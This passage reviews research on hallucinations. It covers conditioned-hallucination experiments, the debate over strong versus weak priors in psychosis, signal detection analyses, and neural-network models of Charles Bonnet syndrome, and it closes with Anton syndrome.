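where *u* is the evidence, scored as the chance of detecting a tone of that loudness and as zero when there is no tone. This is the precision-weighted average again, with ν as the ratio of the prior's precision to the evidence's. The table shows the resulting belief that a tone was present for three invented listeners.

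| Listener | No tone | 25% tone | 50% tone | 75% tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a tone at 60%, ν = 1 | 30% | 43% | 55% | 68% |
| Expects a tone at 60%, ν = 3 | 45% | 51% | 58% | 64% |
| Expects a tone at 80%, ν = 1 | 40% | 53% | 65% | 78% |

Raising ν makes absent and very faint tones more believable but has little effect on louder ones. Strengthening the expectation while keeping ν at its ordinary value raises belief by the same amount at every loudness. The voice-hearers' answers resembled the first pattern. Their fitted values of ν were also higher than those of people who did not hear voices, whether or not they had a diagnosis (p = 0.0004), and people with a higher ν were more confident about absent tones.

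People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognize that the checkerboard was becoming a less reliable guide to the tone. Powers and colleagues suggest that these patients may have a strong prior that such links stay fixed, or a weak prior about volatility. They add that resisting change may be a reasonable adaptation for someone whose expectations have constantly proved wrong.

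Some kind of slow learning may still contribute to hallucinations. Buck and colleagues note that people who hallucinate report too many signals even in tasks where the proportion of trials with a signal stays at exactly half throughout. Someone who started out expecting too many signals but learned normally would soon correct that expectation.

The paper's title attributes the hallucinations to overweighted priors, but ν is a ratio, so distrust of the sound would also raise it. Confidence helps to separate the two explanations, as in the light-switch example. The voice-hearers' greater confidence fits an over-precise prior better than distrust of the sound, though it would also make sense if they imagined a tone and counted it as one they heard.

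### Testing the result in other people

Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Reduced Sensory Precision and Increased Reliance on Priors*, found a different pattern in 88 online volunteers with no history of psychosis. They replaced the tone with a voice saying a nonsense word such as "dob" or "yag", to get closer to what people with psychosis hear. Volunteers who had recently had hallucination-like experiences again reported more absent voices, as did those who relied more on their priors. But those with recent experiences also needed a louder voice to detect it, and they tended to be less confident in their answers. That looks more like poor sensory evidence than an over-precise prior. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and most volunteers had very mild experiences, so the study does not overturn the 2017 result, but it suggests that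 a high ν can have more than one cause.

The largest comparison of people with and without hallucinations, *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (2022), supports the link between ν and symptoms. It reports on 249 people who hallucinated and 209 who did not. Rates of conditioned hallucination followed how often people had hallucinated recently more closely than how often they had at their worst. When 40 of those who hallucinated repeated the task later, changes in ν and in their reports of absent tones correlated with changes in how often they had auditory hallucinations in daily life. This is better evidence than a difference between groups because each person serves as their own comparison, and it suggests that ν is not a fixed trait.

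There is less evidence from people who may be developing a psychotic illness. Kafadar and colleagues gave the task to 12 young people at clinical high risk of psychosis. These participants had either mild or brief psychotic symptoms, or declining functioning together with a family history of psychosis or a related personality disorder. None had a prescription for antipsychotic drugs. Their median rate of conditioned hallucinations was 16%, compared with 5% in 12 healthy people. The difference in ν was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.078). A clearer difference was that the high-risk group, like the patients in the 2017 study, failed to register that the link between checkerboard and tone was changing.

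Kafadar and colleagues found no relation between conditioned hallucinations and the severity of the young people's own hallucinations, perhaps because nearly all the participants had similarly low severity scores. The rate of conditioned hallucinations correlated strongly with ν (0.75), but this is weak support for the theory because both numbers come from the same key presses. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* sets out a much larger study, with 500 people at high risk, 500 seeking help for other problems and 500 healthy people. The task is one of a set of measures meant to predict who will have developed psychosis two years later.

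Research on synaesthesia shows that people can report absent tones unusually often without having a high ν. In synaesthesia, one sensation reliably triggers another. For example, a person might always experience the letter A as red. In *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts*, del Rio, Kafadar and colleagues (2024) expected synaesthetes to behave like people who hallucinate. They tested 66 synaesthetes and 92 controls, and compared the results with earlier data from people with auditory hallucinations.

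The synaesthetes said "yes" more often than controls at every loudness, by about a third of a standard deviation, matching the pattern in the last row of the table. The fitted model supported the same explanation. Synaesthetes had stronger beliefs that the tone was present and that the checkerboard went with it, and these beliefs faded more slowly. There was no convincing difference in ν, although the data were too weak to rule one out. The synaesthetes also had more sensitive hearing, but the results held when the researchers matched synaesthetes with controls who had similar thresholds.

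A second version of the task replaced the checkerboard and tone with a striped pattern and a faint pink colour. Synaesthetes detected more of the real colours than controls did, but were no more likely to report a colour that was absent. A strong learned association does not always produce false reports, even in people who regularly perceive things that are not there.

Martin and colleagues asked whether a threatening picture would make the learned tone harder to unlearn, as theories of trauma-related hallucination imply. Volunteers reported absent tones about as often with spiders as with flowers. But among those who saw spiders, people with a stronger fear of them tended to report more absent tones in the early blocks and fewer in the later ones. In the model, their belief in the link between picture and tone also faded faster. The researchers suggest that a personal threat speeds up both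 learning and unlearning. They had not predicted this pattern, and the key interaction barely reached significance (p = 0.0498), so they propose testing the idea by running the task in reverse, with the weak pairings first.

In the same study, volunteers more prone to hallucinations had a higher ν and reported more absent tones with more confidence, as in earlier work. More anxious volunteers had a lower ν and reported fewer absent tones with less confidence. This is odd because anxiety and hallucination-proneness tend to occur together (a correlation of 0.43). Both effects on ν were small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. An earlier experiment with another task had linked anxiety to greater reliance on priors, so the anxiety result needs repeating.

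### Hearing a tone or saying "yes"

All of these studies count key presses, and a person might press "yes" without hearing anything. Fry and colleagues discuss an early experiment in which Howells told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they named colours accurately. Howells got stronger effects than a similar study without the threat. Fry and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pressure changed what people saw or only what they were willing to report.

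Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell a tone from noise, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a tone. The voice-hearers in the 2017 study had both a lower criterion and lower sensitivity. In *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies*, Medcalf-Bell finds the same combination across a wider literature.

A lower criterion alone cannot explain the 2017 results. Under standard signal detection theory, if someone who reports 10% of absent tones and 75% of threshold tones lowers her criterion until she reports 30% of absent tones, she should also report about 92% of threshold tones. The voice-hearers' reports of threshold tones did not rise like this. A lower criterion combined with poorer hearing in noise could still produce the pattern. Signal detection theory also cannot distinguish a criterion that is lower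 because of a change in what people hear from one that is lower because of a change in how they decide.

Powers and colleagues argue that their model settles the matter, because the groups differed in the part that describes perception and not in the part that describes responses. *TAPAS*, which describes the software that many of these studies use, does separate a perceptual model from a response model. But the response model for this task, as Benrimoh and colleagues describe it, has a setting for how noisy a person's choices are and none for a general readiness to say "yes", which weakens the argument. The fitting procedure has to account for any such readiness with a stronger expectation or a higher ν. The checkerboard also appears on every trial of the main task, so no trials of noise alone show how often the same person would report a tone without the cue.

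Martin and colleagues' results raise the same difficulty. Fear of spiders was associated with a shift in the criterion over time but no detectable change in sensitivity. They argue against a purely decisional explanation, partly because, in the model, the change was in beliefs.

Confidence helps somewhat to distinguish hearing a tone from guessing. People held the key longer when they were more confident, so someone who guessed "yes" should have held it only briefly, and the voice-hearers held it longer than other people did. However, people may judge their confidence by how far the evidence exceeds their own criterion for saying "yes". Someone with a low criterion would then feel surer of the same faint impression, so long key presses would not prove that the impression was vivid.

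The brain scans are the strongest evidence that people hear something. During the threshold measurements, Powers and colleagues located areas in the auditory cortex on both sides of the brain where activity rose with the loudness of the tone. On trials with no tone, these areas were more active when participants said "yes" than when they correctly said "no", even though they heard noise and pressed a key in both cases. Electrical stimulation of this region can make patients hear voices. The scans showed no significant differences between the four groups during conditioned hallucinations, so the voice-hearers may have had the same experience as everyone else, only more often.

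The scans have other possible explanations. White noise is random and occasionally contains a little extra energy near 1 kHz, which could excite the tone-responsive areas and prompt a "yes". The person would then be misperceiving a real sound. A listener might also imagine the expected tone, activating much the same areas, without mistaking it for a sound in the room. Even so, the scans make it unlikely that conditioned hallucinations are only a habit of pressing "yes".

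Experiments with rats support the idea that a learned cue can bring back something of the sensation itself. Fry and colleagues describe work by Peter Holland in which rats learned that a tone meant sugar water. Holland then played the tone without the sugar water and gave the rats a drug that made them ill. Afterwards they drank less sugar water, although it had never been paired with illness. The tone must have called up some representation of the taste, which the rats then linked to feeling sick. In ordinary rats this usually works only early in training, and Fry and colleagues suggest that the recalled taste later becomes easier to tell from a real one. In animals with features resembling schizophrenia, the recalled taste appears to stay vivid for longer.

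Del Rio and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people what the absent tone was like, which is the obvious next step. Powers's group is instead using voice-hearers' control over their voices. In a scanning experiment that Berdik describes, voice-hearers try to turn their voices off when they see a red checkerboard and on when they see a green one. The researchers want to know whether people report fewer absent tones when the checkerboard is red, and whether any change in brain activity is concentrated in areas that process sound or in areas associated with inhibition.

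## Degraded speech and faces, and the dispute over strong and weak priors

Volunteers in the conditioned hallucinations task learn an expectation in the laboratory. They already have many others, including expectations about speech and faces, both of which are common in hallucinations. Two studies published in May 2026 tested how such expectations affect what people report hearing or seeing in degraded recordings and pictures.

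### A listener's own guess against an outside hint

Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, used vocoded speech, a kind of degraded speech. A computer divides a recorded word into 16 frequency bands, keeps only the rise and fall of loudness in each band, and applies that pattern to noise. Most people can still understand the result. Blending the 16 loudness patterns makes the word harder to understand, and at 60% clarity, the lowest level in the study, volunteers identified it only about 6% of the time.

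In the main experiment, 98 online volunteers each completed 80 trials, each beginning with a spoken word at 60% clarity. On half the trials, the screen also showed a written word, which the instructions described as the guess of a speech-recognition program that was not always accurate. It was right half the time. On the other trials, volunteers typed their own guess. Since these guesses were nearly always wrong, the researchers made half of them right by synthesising the word the volunteer had typed and playing it for the rest of the trial. They also chose wrong written hints that were about as similar to the spoken word as a typical wrong guess, so a volunteer's own guess was about as reliable as the program's. Volunteers then heard the word at five rising levels of clarity and typed what they heard each time.

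Everyone gave up their own wrong guesses more slowly than wrong hints from the program. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about unusual perceptions held on to theirs more than others did (p = 0.012), but the program's wrong hints influenced them no more than they influenced others. High scorers also gained less from correct hints. These effects were small, with accuracy about two percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in score, both after a correct hint and after a wrong guess of their own. Delusion-prone volunteers also relied more on their own guesses, so the pattern is not specific to hallucinations.

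If Batkovskyte and colleagues are right, hallucination-prone people assign too much precision to predictions they generate themselves and too little to predictions from outside, so no single setting for the strength of priors could produce both effects. But these people may simply distrust computers or dislike changing an answer they have already typed. The researchers suggest testing the role of trust by varying how accurate people believe the hints are. In an earlier experiment by Teufel and colleagues, however, hallucination-prone people gained more than others from outside information about an ambiguous picture. Batkovskyte and colleagues suggest that this information was plainly reliable, whereas a hint from an error-prone program is not.

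Expectations also affect how clear a sound seems to people in general. In *Altered semantic prediction error processing with increasing schizotypal and autistic traits* (2026), listeners rated degraded words as clearer when the rest of the sentence made them predictable, at every level of degradation. People with more schizotypal traits, which resemble mild features of psychosis, tended to give higher clarity ratings, but the correlation was not significant.

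### Faces and voices in a large sample

In *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content*, Pokorny, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested more than 800 adolescents and young adults. The sample included people at clinical high risk of psychosis, people with milder symptoms, people with other psychiatric conditions and healthy people. Participants looked at Mooney faces (pictures of faces reduced to patches of pure black and white) and said whether they saw a face. The researchers analysed only the upside-down pictures because the upright ones were too easy. Participants also listened to sentences that had been vocoded or lowered by an octave and said whether they heard speech.

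People who reported more faces also reported more speech (r = 0.33). A score combining the two tasks correlated with the severity of psychotic symptoms (r = 0.23) and accounted for about 5% of the variation. Of the five kinds of symptom that clinicians rated, only perceptual abnormalities predicted the score once the others were taken into account, and they explained only about 1% more of the variation. The high-risk group scored higher than both healthy people and people with other psychiatric conditions. Pokorny and colleagues put the difference from healthy people at 0.22 standard deviations, but the test statistic they report implies about 0.45.

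The correlation between tasks suggests a tendency shared across sight and hearing. But every picture the researchers analysed contained a face and every clip contained speech, so "yes" was always correct. A person could score highly because they had sharp senses, strongly expected faces and voices, or were quick to press "yes". To check for indiscriminate pressing, the researchers asked participants whether each face they reported was a man or a woman and an adult or a child. Adjusting for accuracy on these questions did not change the main results, which makes indiscriminate pressing less likely, though the researchers accept that it doesn't rule out a response bias. Separating these explanations requires trials with no face or speech.

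### Sensitivity and response bias

With both kinds of trial, researchers can calculate the sensitivity and criterion of signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every trial produces an inner impression of some strength. Signals produce stronger impressions on average, but noise makes the two distributions overlap, and the person says "yes" when the impression exceeds the criterion. Write *H* for the share of signal trials with a "yes" (hits), *F* for the share of noise trials with a "yes" (false alarms), and *z* for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve, so that 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Then

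$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two distributions. Bias, *c*, is the position of the criterion relative to their midpoint, and a negative value means the listener says "yes" more readily. The three listeners below are invented.

| Listener | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
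| Ben | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Carla | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Ben and Carla report the same number of signals that weren't there. Ben hears as well as Anna but accepts weaker impressions as signals, while Carla is unbiased but hears less well.

The criterion should depend on what the listener expects. If *p* is the probability of a signal before the trial, the log-odds rule implies that a listener who wants to be right as often as possible should set

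$$c = -\frac{1}{d'}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In another experiment, Batkovskyte and colleagues played 92 volunteers equal numbers of vocoded words and sounds with no recognisable word, which were made by swapping the high and low frequency bands. At full clarity, the half less prone to hallucinations had a *d′* of 1.88 and almost no bias (*c* = 0.02). The more prone half had a *d′* of 1.57 and leaned towards "yes" (*c* = −0.22). If expectation alone set these criteria, the less prone half behaved as though 49% of the sounds were words, and the more prone half as though 59% were.

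At lower clarity, both groups leaned towards answering "no", perhaps because answering "yes" meant having to type the word. Poor sound alone was therefore not enough to make an expectation of speech dominate their answers. The overall difference in bias between the groups was barely significant.

Medcalf-Bell and colleagues combined 15 studies in which people listened for a faint voice in noise. Five studies compared patients who did and did not hallucinate (210 people), and ten tested people without a diagnosis (1,181 people). Hallucinations were associated with a greater readiness to report hearing a voice, by 0.88 standard deviations among patients and 0.43 in the general population. Results varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find the opposite. When the researchers excluded two outliers and the smallest studies, the overall difference was 0.39 standard deviations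 and the remaining results agreed closely.

Sensitivity was lower in hallucination-prone people without a diagnosis, but only by 0.17 standard deviations. Among patients, those who hallucinated were if anything better at telling voices from noise (by 0.37, p = 0.050). Five small studies are not enough to establish that advantage, but they don't support the idea that patients hallucinate because they detect voices poorly.

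### How poor hearing strengthens an ordinary expectation

Lower sensitivity matters because the formula for the ideal criterion divides by *d′*. Suppose a listener correctly believes that 60% of trials contain a voice, knows how well she hears, and tries to be right as often as possible. The table shows what happens as her hearing gets worse but her expectation stays the same. The last column is the average probability she should assign to a voice being present when she reports one that isn't there.

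| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Hits | False alarms | Confidence in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 21% | 72% |
| 1 | 82% | 46% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 71% | 62% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

With no usable hearing, the listener reports a voice on every trial. Her prior is still accurate, and she is making the best use of it. Poor hearing can therefore cause many false alarms without an abnormal prior, but it should also make her less confident in those reports. A listener who doesn't realise how poor her hearing is could be confidently wrong, because she mistakes noise for good evidence.

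The measured differences in sensitivity are too small to explain much of the bias. In the word experiment, a fall in *d′* from 1.88 to 1.57 would shift the ideal criterion by only 0.04 for someone who expected words 60% of the time, but the groups' criteria differed by 0.24.

Poor input might still lead the brain to rely more on priors over time. *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders* (2026) suggests that the brain does this to compensate for degraded sensory signals. The extra reliance on priors would then be real, but poor evidence would have triggered it.

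*Dynamic predictive templates in perception* presents evidence that false alarms can reflect a change in perception, which the criterion alone cannot show. It finds that false alarms have specific content resembling what the person has recently experienced, which a general readiness to press "yes" would not produce. It also finds that the expectations behind the false alarms grow and fade over several minutes.

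### The case for weak priors

*Hallucinations and Strong Priors* (Corlett, Horga and colleagues, 2018) argues that overly precise priors can cause hallucinations even in healthy people, and that people who hallucinate in daily life are more susceptible to hallucinations induced in the laboratory. It also considers evidence for the opposite view. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes a "canonical" account in which people with psychosis have priors that are too imprecise, sensory signals that are too precise, or both. On this account, their perception follows the senses too closely, and chance events seem important enough to need explaining, which may be how delusions begin. In support, the paper cites patients who resist some visual illusions and fail to dampen sensations caused by their own actions. Patients are also worse than other people at following a smoothly moving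 target with their eyes, but better at following unpredictable changes in its motion.

The best-known evidence is the hollow-mask illusion. Most people who look into a hollow mask see an ordinary face with the nose pointing towards them, although the difference between their two eyes' views indicates that it is hollow. The usual explanation is that a lifetime of seeing convex faces outweighs the depth cues. The cues still have some influence, however. Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012), in *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, found that people's eyes turned inward as if the nose stuck out, but only about half as far as they did for a normal mask.

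*A review of abnormalities in the perception of visual illusions in schizophrenia* (King, Hodgekins and colleagues, 2016) lists five hollow-mask studies with 13 to 30 patients each. In all five, patients were less susceptible to the illusion than healthy people. In one, patients resisted the illusion one and three weeks after entering hospital but no longer did by the week before discharge, so resistance seems to depend on how ill a person is at the time.

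Results for other illusions are less consistent. In some studies but not others, patients resist the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change a circle's apparent size. Several studies found patients more susceptible than other people to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change a line's apparent length. Brightness illusions affected both groups equally. In the largest study of an illusion of contrast, with 153 patients, the difference between the groups was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for lapses of attention. Patients therefore do not have uniformly weak visual priors.

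The hollow-mask result is compatible with the strong-prior account of hallucinations. Patients might resist the illusion because they give more weight to depth cues, with no change in their prior about faces. They could also have a weak prior about the shape of faces and a strong prior for voices. King and colleagues suspect that resistance to illusions has more to do with visual distortions of real objects than with hallucinations, and they call for comparisons between patients who hallucinate and patients who don't. The 2017 conditioned hallucinations study made that comparison, and the patients who didn't hear voices may even have had weak priors, according to *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*.

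### Different levels, different priors

The same paper proposes that one person can have both strong and weak priors, at different levels of the brain's hierarchy. If weak priors at low levels leave basic perception uncertain, the brain may compensate by relying more on abstract knowledge, such as what people usually say. These high-level expectations then act on the sensory areas and help produce a hallucination.

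The proposal could explain why a patient resists a simple illusion but hears words in noise, but the evidence for it is mixed. In one study that the paper describes, hallucination-prone people relied more on prior knowledge of both the gist and the details of an ambiguous picture, while delusion-prone people relied less on knowledge of the details. This suggests a difference between hallucinations and delusions more than a general difference between high-level and low-level priors.

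*Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* tested the proposal in people at risk of psychosis, people in a first psychotic episode and healthy controls. The at-risk group used perceptual priors less than first-episode patients did. First-episode patients used the more abstract cognitive priors more than either other group. These results fit the idea that the perceptual and cognitive levels differ, and suggest that the balance between them also changes as the illness develops. But first-episode patients with more perceptual abnormalities used perceptual priors less, the opposite of what one would expect from the strong-prior account.

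The levels are also hard to separate. People who hallucinate overweight the link between a checkerboard and a tone, even though that link is hardly abstract.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Circular inference is another explanation, in which the initial weights may be reasonable but the brain counts the same information more than once. In *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017) start from the fact that signals travel both up and down the brain's hierarchy, mostly through connections that excite their targets. An expectation sent down to a sensory area could come back up as if it were new evidence, which they describe as seeing what we expect. A sensory signal could also go up and come back down as if it were prior knowledge, making us expect what we see. Inhibition normally cancels these returning signals.

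They tested the idea with 25 people with schizophrenia and 25 healthy controls. In each trial, participants first saw two baskets, whose sizes indicated how strongly a fisherman preferred each of two lakes (the prior). They then saw the lakes with different proportions of red and black fish (the evidence) and judged how likely it was that a red fish had come from one lake or the other.

Suppose the baskets are equal, and 80% of the fish in the left lake are red but only 20% in the right. If the fish caught is red, the odds that it came from the left lake are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Someone who counts this evidence twice multiplies the odds by four again, reaches 16 to 1, and is 94% sure. Distrusting the baskets or the fish could only make a person respond less to that source than Bayes' rule recommends, so an exaggerated response is a sign of double counting.

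Jardri and colleagues found such responses, especially among patients, and a model with echoes fitted both groups better than models without them. Patients counted the visible evidence too many times, and the more they did this, the more severe their positive symptoms were (the group that includes hallucinations and delusions). Patients also gave less weight to the baskets than controls did and were no more prone to count them repeatedly. This is closer to the weak-prior account, although when all the red fish were in one lake, the baskets still influenced patients while controls ignored them. The task tests reasoning about visible fish, so patients might combine sounds and expectations differently.

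Circular inference may also apply to the noisy-speech experiment. A volunteer's first guess came from the sound, so it was not independent information when the original word continued. A volunteer who treated it as a separate reason to expect the guessed word would have used the first hearing twice. This would make a wrong guess hard to give up even without an unusually strong prior, and it would not affect a written hint in the same way.

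The dispute is still open. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) lists strong priors, weak priors and circular inference as competing explanations of hallucinations in schizophrenia. It favours another explanation, that people too readily accept internally generated images and sounds as real.

### Which strong priors could produce hallucinations?

Simulations by Buck and colleagues help narrow down the possible explanations. A candidate change had to make a simulated listener more likely to report signals and more confident in false alarms, and had to be a plausible result of excess dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Drugs that raise dopamine can cause psychotic symptoms, drugs that block its receptors relieve them, and stimulating dopamine release in part of the striatum makes mice behave as if they confidently hear sounds that are absent.

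| Change to the simulated listener | Readier to say "yes" | More confident false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier senses | No | Yes |
| Faster learning about signals or rewards | No | Yes |
| Slower learning about signals or rewards | No | No |
| Starts out expecting signals and learns slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Starts out expecting a reward for "yes" and learns slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Learns more when a signal is present than when it is absent | Yes | Yes |
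| Learns more from reward than from its absence | No | Yes |
| Learns fastest when a signal and a reward coincide | Yes | Yes |

Slow learning, the model's version of a strong prior, passed only when the listener started with a biased expectation. A listener who starts without one can also acquire it by learning unevenly, even if she never stops learning. Suppose signals occur on half the trials, and she moves her expectation of a signal 20% of the way towards certainty after each signal but only 10% of the way towards zero after each absence. If we ignore what she hears on each trial, her expectation will settle at about two-thirds.

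Two of the four successful candidates involve reward, so passing the tests does not guarantee that perception has changed. In the model, a listener's stated confidence combines how likely a signal seems with how rewarding the listener expects "yes" to be. A listener who merely wants to report a voice can therefore produce confident false alarms. The confidence test may also be less reliable than it seems. Buck and colleagues describe the link between hallucinations and confident false alarms as well replicated, but Medcalf-Bell and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed rarely reported confidence. The simulations also left out circular inference.

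The claim that priors overwhelm evidence can still be true in a limited sense. Some people give a particular expectation, such as that a voice is present or that their first guess was right, more weight than its reliability justifies. The same people may give too little weight to a correct hint or to their knowledge of what faces look like. Relying heavily on an expectation is not in itself a mistake, since the listener with no usable hearing was right to report a voice on every trial, as long as she was only 60% sure.

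## What people see after losing sight, and how they tell imagery from perception

Some people who lose their sight continue to see things. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with damaged vision and no psychiatric illness have visual hallucinations, which they usually know are unreal. In the much rarer Anton syndrome, people who have gone blind insist that they can see.

### Charles Bonnet syndrome

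Jones and Moosajee (2025), in *Charles Bonnet syndrome*, describe the syndrome's hallucinations as vivid and silent, ranging from brief flickers of coloured pattern to elaborate scenes with faces, animals and fantastical landscapes. Episodes last from seconds to hours and can recur for years. Macular degeneration, glaucoma and cataracts can lead to the syndrome.

Estimates of how common Charles Bonnet syndrome is depend on what researchers count. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) reports that about half of visually impaired patients have simple hallucinations such as flashes and dots, but only about 15% see complex things such as people or animals. *It Is All One-Sided* puts the syndrome at 10% of ophthalmology patients. *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* estimates that 20% of people with moderate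 to severe visual impairment have it, or about 47 million worldwide. The true figures may be higher, because many doctors have never heard of the syndrome and patients often hide it for fear that others will think them mentally ill.

For *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024) interviewed ten people with the syndrome. Nine said their hallucinations looked as real as normal sight or similar to it. But 75% of those who answered could tell the images were unreal, compared with 50% of a group with Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia, two brain diseases that also cause visual hallucinations.

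Many researchers count people as having Charles Bonnet syndrome only if they have insight, meaning they know the images aren't real. Nielsen, Bjerager and colleagues (2026) did this in *Charles Bonnet syndrome in patients referred for cataract surgery*, so their figures would exclude anyone who took the images for real. Reichert and colleagues add that some patients gain insight only on reflection, or after someone else corrects them.

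When people lose their sight abruptly, the hallucinations tend to start hours or days later. This delay is an important clue to the cause.

### A network that loses its input

Neurons tend to keep their average activity near a set level. If their input drops, they become more excitable over hours or days, a process called homeostatic plasticity. Reichert and colleagues proposed that this adjustment overshoots after sight loss and tested the idea in a deep Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that can generate images like those in its training data.

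The network has a layer of input units, which hold the image, and three hidden layers above it. Each unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the units connected to it:

$$P(\text{unit } i \text{ is on}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}s_j\right)}}$$

Here *s*ⱼ is 1 if unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units *i* and *j*. The bias, *b*ᵢ, sets how readily unit *i* switches on without input from the others. The sum in the exponent is the log-odds that the unit is on, so the bias works like a prior that signals from other units raise or lower.

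The researchers trained one network on 60,000 images of simple shapes and another on 60,000 handwritten digits, and recorded how active each hidden unit normally was. Then they blanked the input. From that point they left the connections alone and changed only the biases, in many small steps:

$$\Delta b_i = \eta\,(a_i^{*} - a_i)$$

The unit's normal activity is *a*ᵢ\*, its current average is *a*ᵢ, and η sets how fast its bias adjusts. Suppose a unit that is normally on 20% of the time falls to 2% when the input goes blank. With η at 0.1, its bias rises by 0.018 in the first step. Without help from other units, the bias would have to rise by about 2.5 to restore the unit's activity, and that would take well over 100 steps.

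To find out what the hidden units represented, the researchers passed their activity back down through a copy of the network to produce a picture. The pictures stayed blank for a while as the biases rose, then recognisable digits appeared quite suddenly and activity recovered much faster. This is probably because units in the same learned pattern excite one another, so once enough of them are on, they activate the rest. A single network produced various digits over time, as a patient may see different things in different episodes.

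The silent period occurred because Reichert and colleagues held the input units at "off", which in this network counts as evidence that nothing is there. An observer with no evidence at all should fall back on the prior immediately, but here the learned patterns outweighed the blank input only after the biases had risen far enough.

The same adjustment can also help. When the researchers blacked out 65% of each image's pixels, the network's representations became much less useful for identifying the object, but performance returned almost to normal after the biases adapted. A mechanism that helps with poor sight could therefore cause hallucinations when sight gets even worse.

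Several other results match reports from patients. When only the top half of the input was blank, the network hallucinated shapes in that half, mostly ones small enough to fit there. Some patients likewise see things only in the damaged part of their visual field. Switching off the lowest hidden layer after the network had adapted stopped the images, much as magnetic stimulation of early visual areas had stopped one patient's hallucinations. If the network kept learning from the blank input, it lost the ability to produce the images, which may be why some patients' hallucinations eventually fade.

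The network hallucinated even without a total loss of input. When the researchers showed it a single unchanging image, its hidden layers at first represented the image correctly but later represented objects that were not in it. The units for those objects had become more excitable after a long period of low activity.

This slow process differs from the brain's moment-to-moment reweighting of its signals. The people who judged the height of a bar by sight and touch reset their weights within a second. If such reweighting alone caused Charles Bonnet syndrome, hallucinations could begin as soon as sight failed. The delay therefore favours a slower change, although the brain might also need days to learn that its eyes have become unreliable. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* treats the two ideas as levels of one account, in which sight loss makes visual signals less precise and neurons respond by adjusting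 their excitability.

Reichert and colleagues added a setting to their network that controls the balance between signals from below and signals from above, meant to represent the brain chemical acetylcholine. Tilting the balance towards signals from above, as they suppose happens in drowsiness, made the network hallucinate after less adaptation, and patients do tend to hallucinate when drowsy. In the network given one unchanging image, a modest tilt towards signals from below made the hidden layers represent the real image again, so the evidence had still been reaching the network.

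The researchers intended only a qualitative match with patients. They chose the speed of adjustment themselves, so the network cannot predict how many hours the silence should last. It also has no part that could recognise an image as unreal. The researchers argue that patients keep their insight because the syndrome affects only visual areas and leaves reasoning intact. This is plausible, but the simulation did not test it.

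### Simulating what hallucinations look like

Suzuki and colleagues tried to reproduce how different hallucinations look, using networks trained on photographs. They combined a classifier, which sorts pictures into a thousand categories, with a generator, which produces realistic pictures. They picked a unit in the classifier, such as the one for "flower", and repeatedly altered a picture to make that unit more active. Altering the pixels directly gave strange, dreamlike pictures, while altering the generator's input gave much more natural ones.

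To simulate Charles Bonnet syndrome, the researchers blurred the centre of the starting picture, used the generator and chose the target unit in advance, so the result was unrelated to the scene. Targeting a lower layer of the classifier produced colours and textures instead of objects. To simulate the effects of psychedelic drugs, they left out the generator and amplified whatever features the starting picture already activated.

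All the patients who could do the matching task chose pictures made with the generator as closest to their own hallucinations, while 77 people who had recently taken psychedelics mostly chose pictures made without it. These choices are good evidence that the pictures resemble the experiences but weak evidence about causes, because the researchers chose the settings to fit existing descriptions and say they did not intend the networks to map onto disease mechanisms. The researcher also selects what the simulation shows, such as a flower, so it cannot explain why a patient sees one. The psychedelic users rated their complex hallucinations at 3.16 on a scale from 1 (completely dependent on the scene) to 5 (completely independent), which is less dependent than the simulation assumed.

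*Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* describes a network that hallucinates without slow adaptation. The researchers trained it on handwritten digits, then gradually shifted it from a waking mode to a more dreamlike one. Small shifts added strokes to the input digit, and the largest replaced it with unrelated but still digit-like forms. As in Reichert's network, the hallucinated content came from the training images.

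### Anton syndrome

*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) reports on an 83-year-old woman who had lost her sight through strokes in both occipital lobes, at the back of the brain. She walked into objects but denied having any trouble seeing, and she invented descriptions of her surroundings. Neurologists call this confabulation, a term that does not imply an intention to deceive.

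Doctors can miss the condition. The eyes and the nerves leading from them may be healthy, so the pupils still respond to light. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* notes that a patient's denial and confident descriptions can also hide how little they see.

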